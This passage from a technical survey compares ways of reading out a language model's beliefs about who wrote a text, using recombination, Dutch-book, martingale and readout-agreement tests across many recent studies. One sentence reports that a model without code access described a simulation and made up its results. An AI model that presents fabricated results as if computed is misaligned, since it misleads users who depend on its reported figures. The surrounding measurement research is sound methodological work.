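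The experimenter then measures the probability of yes without naming a speaker. If it is close to 0.763, the weights pass the check. Another readout with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 would predict 0.57, so the two readouts can't both match the measured probability.

The average has to use probabilities. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) subtracts the log-probabilities of two answer tokens to get a persona's log-odds, then converts these to a probability. Averaging the log-odds before converting them would give 0.814 in this example. People ask doctors about prescriptions more often than they ask parents, so the question is evidence about the speaker, and the experimenter should also estimate the weights with the question in place.

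One question is not enough to test the weights. Weights of 0.658 on a doctor and 0.342 on a pharmacist would also predict 0.763, as would 0.804 on a doctor and 0.196 on a parent. A second question, such as whether the writer will see the patient at breakfast, can distinguish these possibilities. If the probability of yes is 0.9 for the parent and 0.05 for the others, the original posterior predicts 0.14, the weights without a parent predict 0.05, and the weights without a pharmacist predict 0.22. With three candidates, two well-chosen questions determine the weights, and any further question tests them.

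Each question needs its own comparison, because errors can cancel out in an average. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared real people's changes of belief with simulated ones. For several models, including Claude Opus 4.6, the main tests showed no systematic difference, but splitting the results by topic revealed differences that had cancelled out.

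### When the persona prompts are at fault

A mismatch doesn't show which part is wrong. Suppose the weights are right, but "A doctor wrote this note:" produces a stereotyped doctor who says yes with probability 0.99. The recombined prediction rises to 0.830, while the model's prediction without a named speaker is still 0.763. An experimenter who blamed the weights would have to lower the doctor's weight from 0.741 to 0.633 to make the two predictions match. A speaker missing from the list, such as the nurse, could also cause a mismatch.

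The wording of a persona prompt matters because similar prompts can request different things. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) distinguishes between telling a model that its user is from a certain country, asking it to answer as a person from that country, and asking it to predict such a person's answer. Recombination needs predictions with the candidate as the speaker. Telling an assistant that its user is a doctor changes only who it is talking to, and asking it to predict a doctor's answer produces the assistant's opinion of doctors.

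Estimating these predictions from samples adds noise. In *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026), 31 personas judged each item ten times at temperature 1, and on average 82% of a persona's runs agreed. With ten runs, an estimate of a probability of 0.8 has a standard error of 0.13, so token probabilities are better where available.

### Recombination on 2026 models

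The mixture formula is a case of the law of total probability, which holds for any hidden cause. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether seven models' estimates satisfy this law when the models have to infer the cause from records in the prompt. In one item, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and the hidden cause is whether one newspaper is careful or careless. The exact probabilities satisfy 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Each model estimated all five numbers in separate conversations, so it couldn't adjust one answer to fit another.

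Potash measured the gap between the direct and recombined answers in log-odds, a scale on which 0.763 and 0.57 are 0.89 apart. It also asked some questions in three wordings, which separated noise from gaps that persisted across all three.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Rewording noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
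| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

The last two columns use fewer questions and give more weight to large gaps, so DeepSeek's persistent gap is larger than its average gap. The persistent gap is statistically distinguishable from zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. Gemini and GLM have the same average gap, but most of GLM's comes from rewording noise, and averaging over several wordings would reduce that noise.

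Potash knew the true probabilities, so he could see which side was closer to the truth when the gap exceeded 0.5. The recombined answer was closer in 64% of these cases for Gemini, 38% for DeepSeek, and 28% for Haiku. DeepSeek's largest errors were in the probabilities of the hidden cause, which correspond to the weights on speakers. Haiku was about equally wrong about the cause and about the predictions given the cause. An experimenter therefore can't assume in advance whether errors come from the weights, the persona prompts, or both.

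A large gap is still a useful warning. Within each model, direct answers with gaps above 0.5 had 2.2 to 4.8 times the error of those with gaps below 0.1. Part of this relationship is automatic, since two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth.

### Dutch books

A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if a statement is true, and a gambler will buy or sell it at a price in pounds equal to the model's probability for that statement. If the model gives a probability of 0.6 that a doctor wrote the note and 0.5 that someone else did, the gambler pays £1.10 for both tickets. Exactly one of them pays out, so the gambler loses 10p. If the two probabilities added up to less than 1, the gambler would lose money by selling both tickets.

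Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books in 30 scenarios about future events. Ten tested whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite added up to 1, ten whether a narrower claim ever got a higher probability than a broader one, and ten whether two wordings of the same event got the same probability. In one scenario, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 60% probability that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbas on a certain date, but an 80% probability to the narrower claim that it would control at least 75%.

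Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B failed more than half of the scenarios on almost every test when each question was in a separate chat. When the questions shared a chat, Gemini failed three of the 30 scenarios and Gemma failed one.

Both results are hard to interpret. Filbry and colleagues sampled the answers at a temperature of 0.7 and counted any discrepancy as a failure, so some failures in separate chats may be noise of the kind Potash measured. In a shared chat, a model can pass the first test by subtracting its previous answer from 1. Coherence is also weak evidence about who is speaking, because probabilities of 0.01 for a doctor and 0.99 for anyone else would pass as easily as the reverse.

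### Updating with and without reasoning

Filbry and colleagues also tested how models update on evidence. In a version of twenty questions with 40 target animals, the model asked the questions and judged how well each animal fitted all the answers so far. The researchers compared these judgments with what Bayes' rule gives when applied to the model's own probabilities for each answer. This check doesn't require knowing the true posterior, so an experimenter could use it for speakers by comparing a model's judgment of a whole text with its judgments of each sentence, combined in the same way.

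The second task did have a known posterior. A prompt described eight invented proteins, gave a prior, and specified how likely each experimental result was for each protein. The model had to identify a protein from the results of up to six experiments.

Five open-weight models did badly on both tasks without reasoning. By the end, the probability they gave the true answer was at least 30 percentage points lower than that given by an ideal Bayesian that chose its own questions or experiments. In a smaller example with four proteins, one measurement favoured the most likely protein over the next most likely by 29 to 1. Gemma 4 31B put the odds at 1.8 to 1 without reasoning, but gave the exact posterior when it reasoned.

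The three models that supported reasoning came close to the exact posterior on the protein task when they used it. In the game of twenty questions, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. A harder protein task had no formula for the likelihoods, so Filbry and colleagues calculated a reference posterior by simulation. The table shows this posterior for a four-protein example, alongside Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers.

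| Protein | Reference | Reasoning only | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.266 |

When the model couldn't run code, it described a simulation and made up the results. It wrote a correct simulation when it could run Python.

These experiments show that models can apply Bayes' rule explicitly, especially when the prompt supplies the prior and the likelihoods. Continuing the note about the fever is a different task, because the prompt supplies neither a prior for doctors nor the likelihood of each sentence they might write, and the model predicts the next word without writing out a calculation. The models that failed without reasoning were also answering questions about hypotheses, so their failures don't show whether models follow Bayes'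 rule when they continue a text. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) similarly distinguishes inference over tokens, where small transformers are roughly Bayesian, from consistency about stated propositions.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) separates the coherence of stated beliefs from their effect on decisions, and notes that someone can sincerely hold beliefs that break the rules of probability. Conversely, a model could state a coherent posterior that has no influence on what it writes. Recombination can test for this by using the posterior from the model's reasoning as the weights and comparing the result with the model's ordinary continuation.

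### Beliefs that should not drift

A Bayesian can expect its probabilities to change, but not in a particular direction. In the earlier example, the parent has a probability of 0.111. This rises to 0.789 if the next word is "Love", which has a probability of 0.042, and falls to 0.081 after any other word. The average is 0.042 × 0.789 + 0.958 × 0.081, or 0.111 again. Under this rule, called the martingale property, a model's later probability for a speaker, averaged over the texts it might generate next, equals its present one. The model generates the added text from what it already has, so that text can't contain new information about who wrote the note.

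The branching test satisfies this rule automatically, but label probabilities can violate it, so the rule is a useful check on them. An experimenter could measure the label probabilities after the note, generate 100 continuations at temperature 1, and measure them again after each continuation. If the doctor's probability is 0.74 after the note but averages 0.90 after the continuations, the labels and the continuations don't come from one consistent distribution.

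In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) used a check for data whose order doesn't matter, such as coin tosses. A model's prediction for the next toss should equal its average prediction for a later toss, made after it has generated the tosses in between. They tested models from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4 and compared the results with the range expected from an exact Bayesian predictor.

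| Data in the prompt | Generated by the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 coin tosses | 25 tosses | Most models within the range, but GPT-4 outside it for two of three coins |
| 50 coin tosses | 100 tosses | More models outside the range |
| 100 numbers from a bell curve | 50 numbers | Clear deviations for every model except GPT-3.5 |
| 80 patients with or without a symptom and a disease | 40 patients | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 outside the range |

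Falck and colleagues concluded that these models' learning from examples is not Bayesian. They were cautious about long continuations because a model may lose track of the task. A model with a 1% chance of losing track at each step has a 63% chance of doing so within 100 steps. The long runs of coin tosses are therefore weaker evidence than the bell-curve and patient data, where models deviated within 50 steps. Falck and colleagues also suggested that post-training may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on coin tosses than the largest GPT-3 model.

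### Bayesian on average over orderings

The main reply concerns a related failure. For coin tosses, a Bayesian's prediction doesn't depend on the order of the examples, but a language model's usually does. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that this rules out exact Bayesian inference and ask how much it costs. They prove that

average error of one ordering = error of the averaged prediction + cost of relying on one ordering

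where error means the extra log loss compared with an exact Bayesian. After 256 coin tosses, the error of Qwen2.5-7B was 0.020 bits per prediction, and for sequences of four symbols it was 0.039. They traced the order effects to the signal that tells a transformer where each token is. Small transformers trained without this signal made the same prediction for every ordering. Ordinary text needs it, since the order of words matters.

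Low error after 256 tosses is easy to achieve, because simply predicting the observed frequency nearly matches the Bayesian prediction. With only a few examples, the Qwen models were closer to the Bayesian prediction than to the raw frequency, but raw frequency is a weak baseline because it gives zero probability to any symbol not yet seen. An error of 0.020 bits also doesn't rule out substantial order effects, since by an inequality in the paper, the predictions from two orderings could still typically differ by as much as 17 percentage points.

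The two papers measure different things, so both can be right. Chlon and colleagues score predictions on data from a known source, whereas Falck and colleagues let the model continue from its own output, where small errors can build up. The second setup is closer to counting characters in continuations. The reply is also of limited use for studying speakers, because an experimenter can't reorder a story or a dialogue in this way.

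### Newer tests of drift

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, applied the property to reasoning. A second model judged how confident a model seemed at the start and end of its reasoning, and they fitted

change in belief = M × initial belief + constant

For a Bayesian, M should be zero. If M is 0.1, a model that starts with a probability of 0.8 moves up by 0.06 more, on average, than one that starts at 0.2. M was positive across models including GPT-4o and Llama 4, on forecasts, contested opinions and decisions about academic papers. M would also be positive for a model that began cautiously and became more confident for good reasons. But on questions with known answers, higher values of M went with less accurate conclusions, which counts against that explanation.

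A stable belief can still be inaccurate. When Kim and colleagues let Llama-3.1-8B's repeated answers settle after their early drift, the settled answers were right on 50% of a set of common-sense questions, compared with 78% when they asked directly. Starting the sequence with five independently sampled answers brought accuracy back to 78%. Training the model to drift less didn't consistently improve its calibration.

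Nobody appears to have run Falck and colleagues' test on the leading models of 2026. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) describes a suitable design for transformers trained on choice problems. The design is to generate many independent continuations of the same history, record how the probability of each action changes, and test whether the average changes are all zero. The same procedure would work on any model whose token probabilities are available, with speakers in place of actions and label probabilities as the readout.

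## Where the methods disagree and why

The readouts estimate different things and go wrong in different ways, so we should expect them to disagree somewhat even if a model has a single distribution over speakers.

| Readout | What the model reads | Access needed | What it estimates if all goes well | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized probability | The text as a quotation, then a question | Written replies | The assistant's judgment of who is speaking | Over- or underconfident numbers |
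| Label probability | The text, then a cue such as "Author:" | Token probabilities | The posterior, including the model's own prior | Several names compete for one speaker |
| Likelihood scoring | A description of each candidate, then the text | Token probabilities of a given text | The likelihood, to combine with a chosen prior | Small biases add up over many tokens |
| Counted continuations | The text alone | Sampled text | How often the model writes as each candidate | Classifier mistakes, and uniform samples after post-training |
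| Linear probe | The text alone | Activations | Whatever its training labels represent | Relies on wording or on the mix of training labels |

Two readouts can both be right and still disagree because they measure different quantities. For the note about the fever, label probabilities from an ideal model would give the doctor a probability of 0.741, while likelihood scoring with equal priors would give 0.571. Disagreements are harder to explain when two readouts are supposed to measure the same quantity.

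### Answering a question and continuing a text

Hu and Levy (2023) made an early comparison, on grammar and word prediction, in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. In one example, an experimenter gives a model the phrase "The keys to the cabinet" and reads the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word. The experimenter can also quote the phrase, ask which word is most likely to come next, and read the probabilities of the same two words. A model that could report its own predictions perfectly would give the same numbers both ways.

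Hu and Levy tested six models from the GPT-3 and Flan-T5 families, and the two methods gave different results. The direct method was usually at least as accurate. The methods agreed less as the task and prompt became less like plain next-word prediction. They concluded that a wrong answer to a question is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) similarly argues that the extra work of understanding and answering a question can hide what a small model knows.

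*Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar gap for probabilities. In one example, a prompt gave Llama-3.3-70B the rates of burnout, anxiety and depression among hospital workers inside and outside surgical wards. When asked in a multiple-choice question for the probability that a worker called Sam had anxiety, the model assigned a probability of 99.96% to the correct option, 11%. When it completed a reply about Sam's condition, it favoured anxiety, citing the 13% rate in surgical wards. It had already answered when it calculated that burnout was more likely, at 14.56% compared with 10.54% for anxiety. The two prompts set different tasks, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of answering a question.

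### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) compared the distribution a model writes down with the distribution of its repeated answers. In one test, they asked GPT-4o to produce A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. It produced A in all 200 calls, but when they asked it to describe the distribution, it gave 0.70 and 0.30. The prompt already contained those numbers, so the model may have copied them.

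Their survey test is more informative because the model had to supply the distribution itself. GPT-4o answered 100 opinion questions as 100 personas, each defined by six characteristics such as age, education and party. On average, about 46% of its pooled answers to a question would have to change to match the answers of real Americans. When the researchers instead asked the model once for the whole population's distribution of answers, the figure was 22%.

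In a smaller test with 50 calls for each combination of persona and question, 57% of the combinations produced the same answer every time. This would be reasonable for one person with settled opinions, but not for the many people who fit each description.

Post-training makes this problem worse. Jang and colleagues compared three base models with their post-trained versions on five distributions. The average share of answers that would have to change was about 20% for each base model, and 34%, 45% and 54% for the post-trained versions. In another model family, OLMo-2, the share rose at every stage of post-training, from 24% to 44%. Further pre-training without instructions had no such effect on Qwen2.5.

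Changing the temperature can't fix this. For some distributions, GPT-4o's most likely answer led the next by more than 14 nats. Turning a 14-nat lead into a 70:30 split would take a temperature of nearly 17, and the service allows at most 2. Varying the prompt worked better. Randomly changing the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona description reduced the mismatch with the real survey from 46% to 36%. For two open-weight models, pooling the answers across these variations also brought them closer to the distribution that the same model had described. Part of the gap may therefore arise because a model gives one answer to each exact wording, and that answer changes with the wording.

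In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison on nine tasks with 17 models, including several released in 2026. To get a simulated distribution, they asked a model many times for one person's choice, survey answer or trait, and pooled the replies. To get a verbalized distribution, they asked the model once for the whole population's distribution. The table shows how far each is from the real human distribution, so lower is better. The last row shows the distance that sampling error alone would produce in the human data.

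| Model | Games, simulated | Games, verbalized | Survey, simulated | Survey, verbalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3 | 5.4 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.7 | 8.9 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.9 | 6.5 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Centaur-70B | 16.9 | 32.3 | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| Sampling error | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Most general-purpose models described people more accurately than they simulated them. Their simulated answers also varied less than people's real ones. The leading general-purpose models reproduced between 53% and 70% of the standard deviation in people's responses, while Centaur-70B, a model trained further on data from psychology experiments, reproduced 93%.

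Ranking the models by their simulated distributions and by their verbalized ones gave only somewhat similar results, with a correlation of 0.51. Centaur-70B came second on simulated distributions and last on verbalized ones. Its training may have taught it to make each choice about as often as people do without teaching it to describe those proportions. It may also be worse at answering questions in general, since it scored 38% on a multiple-choice economics contest where the best models scored about 96%. An experimenter who used only one method could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about which model represents people best.

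Token probabilities and sampled answers are more closely related. If a single token determines the answer, its probability should equal the share of runs that give that answer. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, checked this by asking OLMo-2-7B each of their survey questions 100 times. The average distance between the sampled answers and the distribution from token probabilities was 0.034. For a question with two equally likely answers, chance alone would produce a difference of about 0.04 in 100 runs, so chance could explain nearly all of the distance they found.

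Lutz and colleagues tested only one model, and both of their measurements concerned the same multiple-choice answer. Their result doesn't show that the probability of "doctor" after "The speaker is a" matches the share of free continuations in which a doctor is speaking. The probability and the share come from different prompts, and a classifier has to identify the speaker of each continuation.

### The same coin tosses in two forms

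Two readouts can also respond to different parts of the prompt. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. Some prompts listed up to 64 coin tosses in order, and others gave only the numbers of heads and tails, which is the same evidence for an ideal observer. In still others, a source stated the coin's probability of heads.

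The researchers measured two readouts. The continuation is the probability the model gives to heads as the next outcome in the sequence. The estimate is the number of heads it expects in the next 100 tosses, divided by 100. They measured both in six models, but only the estimate in the three largest.

They then calculated how much each readout changed when the proportion of heads in the prompt changed. A slope of 1 means that the readout changed by the same amount as the proportion, and a slope of 0 means that it didn't change. The table gives the slopes for Llama-3.1-8B.

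| Readout | Record of 64 tosses | Stated rate |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| Estimate | 0.02 | 0.99 |

The model's next-token predictions followed the tosses and ignored the stated rate, while its answer to a question did the opposite. The answers of the other two small models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, also followed the tosses only weakly, with slopes of 0.20 and 0.32. But the separation was less complete in Qwen3-8B, whose next-token predictions followed both the tosses (slope 0.45) and the stated rate (0.38).

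The wording of the question explains part of this. When the researchers asked for the probability that the next toss would be heads, the three small models' estimates followed the record with slopes between 0.43 and 0.66. After Qwen3-8B counted the heads in its written reasoning, its slope rose to 0.96. Conversely, a summary had little effect on Qwen3-8B's continuation until the model wrote out 16 simulated tosses, after which its continuation followed the summary almost exactly.

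Larger models needed less help. Without written reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B's estimate followed the record with a slope of 0.97, although the model counted the heads correctly only 7% of the time.

If speakers work in the same way, the sentence "A doctor wrote this note" could strongly affect how a small model answers questions about the writer while barely affecting how it continues the note. A page of the doctor's own writing could do the opposite. An experimenter who uses the description with one readout and the writing with another might then mistake a difference in the evidence for a difference in the model's distribution.

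### How much evidence a prediction is worth

Li and colleagues also separate the content of a belief from its weight. The content is what the model predicts now, and the weight is how many new observations would count as much as that prediction. One head in two tosses and 20 heads in 40 both suggest a probability of 0.5, but the next toss should change the first estimate much more.

To measure weight, they added new tosses and fitted

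prediction after the new tosses = c + a × π + S × κ

weight = m × a / S

Here π is the proportion of heads in the old evidence, κ is the proportion in the new tosses, m is the number of new tosses, and c is a constant. The slopes a and S measure how much the old and new evidence affect the final prediction. For an ideal observer with a uniform prior who sees 64 tosses and then 16 more, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, so the weight is 64.

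The table shows the effective number of tosses for five of the models when they saw 64 tosses and answered without reasoning. An ideal observer would score 64 in every column.

| Model | Record, expected heads in 100 | Summary, expected heads in 100 | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
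| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The weight depended on both the form of the evidence and the question, and the largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. The researchers also compared records and summaries that had led to estimates within 0.02 of each other. After the same 16 new tosses, the estimates moved by different amounts in five of the six models given this test. In four of those five, the estimate based on a summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on a record. In the fifth, Qwen3.8-27B, the estimate based on a record moved 2.5 times as far.

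Layout also affected how strongly Llama-3.1-8B's continuation responded to new tosses. When 16 new tosses started a new line after a record of 64, the slope of the response was 0.36, compared with an ideal of 0.20. When the same tosses continued the record's line, the slope was zero.

Li and colleagues propose that these models keep no running count of the evidence and instead recover its weight each time by re-reading the text. Results from models that reasoned before answering support this idea. Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-122B wrote down the old counts and added the new ones, and the 64 tosses then counted as between 58 and 67 in either form. When a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong count. The evidence for the mechanism is still indirect. The researchers used the smaller models to make predictions about the larger ones before testing them. The predictions about what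 determines the weight held in five of six cases, but those about the form of that dependence held in only three of eight.

### Beliefs installed by steering

Steering changes a model's activations without adding text for it to re-read. Li and colleagues took the average difference in activations between coin-flip records with 75% and 25% heads and added it once at the end of another record. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, this usually changed the continuation about as much as a real difference in the share of heads would have.

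The change from steering faded quickly when new evidence arrived. After 16 new tosses, at most 12% of it remained in Llama-3.1-8B and at most 24% in Qwen3-8B, compared with 42% and 43% of the effect of a real record. A passage of the same length about a town library left the steered change in place, so distance alone doesn't explain the fading. Steering also had almost no effect on the estimates the two models gave when asked. Steering towards heads rather than tails changed Llama's estimate by at most 0.005 and Qwen's by at most 0.05.

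Unlike the other two models, Qwen3.8-27B kept between 34% and 61% of the steered change after 16 tosses, compared with 29% for a real record, and its stated estimate moved too. Most of its layers carry a state forward from token to token instead of attending to all the earlier text. That design may explain the difference, but the model is also newer and larger.

These results concern a single addition to the activations. When the researchers steered at every position, the effect was much more like the constant shift in log-odds that Bigelow and colleagues had described. A steered persona could therefore look the same as an inferred one in the next sentence, then either disappear or persist depending on the model and the steering method. An experimenter has to continue the text with evidence for a different speaker to find out which happens.

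### Finding the cause of a disagreement

Suppose an assistant, when asked, gives a probability of 0.6 that the speaker in the note is a doctor, but 95 of its 100 continuations of the note have a doctor as the speaker. This gap could have several causes, and an experimenter can test for each by changing one part of the procedure.

| Cause | How it could affect the note about the fever | Test |
|---|---|---|
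| Different questions | One readout uses equal priors and the other uses the model's own | Apply the same prior to both |
| Different speakers answering | The assistant answers the question, while a doctor or a parent continues the note | Use a base model for both |
| Evidence in different forms | One prompt describes the writer and the other contains the writing | Give both readouts the same text |
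| Decoding | A low temperature or truncation removes the parent | Sample at temperature 1 without truncation |
| Measurement error | A classifier mistakes parents for doctors, or a reworded question changes the answer | Correct the counts and average over several wordings |

These causes can combine. In the *BehaviorBench* games, the prompt for a simulated distribution gives the rules and asks for a move but doesn't describe a player. A post-trained model could answer as the assistant, whose choices would be more uniform than people's. The verbalized version asks about the population, so both the question and the speaker differ. In the survey task, the prompt does describe a person, but a large gap remains.

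Reasoning can make a model's answers differ between runs. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models reason about a case several times and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities came from differences in the reasoning. Two readouts being compared should therefore start from the same point, either before or after the reasoning.

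### Disagreements that count against a single posterior

Smolin and Wilder also provide the best evidence for a single underlying belief. They asked models 16 different questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two survey-experiment conditions will produce a higher result. Some questions required a probability and others a decision, such as whether to vote a player out or accept a bet.

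They then fitted a model in which one hidden number per case, z, determines every answer. For a yes-or-no decision j, the formula is

log-odds of yes = α_j + β_j × log-odds of z, with β_j above zero

The constants α_j and β_j can differ between questions but not between cases, and a higher z must always make yes more likely. The formula was tested by estimating z from some of the answers and predicting the rest. For the strongest models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models did much worse. Adding a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions. For the best models, one stated probability recovered more than 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers together.

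The Werewolf questions come closest to identifying a speaker, because the model has to infer who one of the players really is from what the players have said. However, all 16 measurements were answers to questions rather than continuations of the players' dialogue, so the result doesn't conflict with the separation Li and colleagues found in small models.

The formula also shows which disagreements are harmless. A weaker model may require a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision, which gives the two questions different constants. One readout may also always be more extreme than another, but both could still reflect a single posterior, because a fixed curve converts one into the other.

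A reversal, in which the two readouts rank the same cases in opposite orders, is more serious. Suppose a model states a probability of 0.8 that a doctor wrote the first note and 0.6 that a doctor wrote the second, but a doctor speaks in 50% of its continuations of the first note and 70% of those of the second. Two readouts that both increase with the same underlying number could not produce this pattern. If the pattern persisted after the experimenter ruled out noise and the other causes in the table, the two readouts would not share one posterior. The slopes for Llama-3.1-8B are a strong case of this kind, since each readout changed with evidence that barely affected the other.

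*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* proposes a test for cases where the truth is known. If a model's stated probability is the belief behind its actions, the actions shouldn't help predict the truth once that probability is known. For speakers, an experimenter could take all the notes for which a model states a 0.6 probability that the writer is a doctor, and compare its continuations. If doctors wrote a larger share of the notes it continues as a doctor than of the others, the continuations use information that the stated probability leaves out. The stated probability would then not be the model's full posterior, but the model could still have a single posterior that its answer reports badly.

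Another test is how the readout changes with new evidence, which is simpler to judge for speakers than for coins. A coin can have any bias, so two observers who both give heads a probability of 0.5 can reasonably update differently after the next toss. With a fixed list of speakers, the probabilities are the whole posterior. Suppose a doctor and a parent are equally likely to have written each of two notes, and the next word in both is "Love", which a parent is 30 times as likely to write. The parent's probability should rise to 30/31, or about 0.97, in both cases. If it rises to 0.97 after one note and 0.6 after the other, the readout isn't tracking a single posterior. The experimenter would first have to check that the factor of 30 holds after both notes, since "Love" fits the end of some notes better than others.

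Most of the evidence on these disagreements comes from coins, games and surveys. None of the studies in this comparison applied all five readouts to the same texts by known speakers. Neplenbroek and colleagues came closer by comparing probes, direct questions and generated stories on the same conversations, but they studied what the assistant assumed about its user, and the assistant wrote the stories. A fuller experiment would run every readout on the same texts in both a base model and its post-trained version. PersonaEval's dialogues could supply texts with known speakers, though many come from famous novels that the models have probably seen. When the readouts disagreed, recombination could show which readout's weights best reproduced the model's own predictions.
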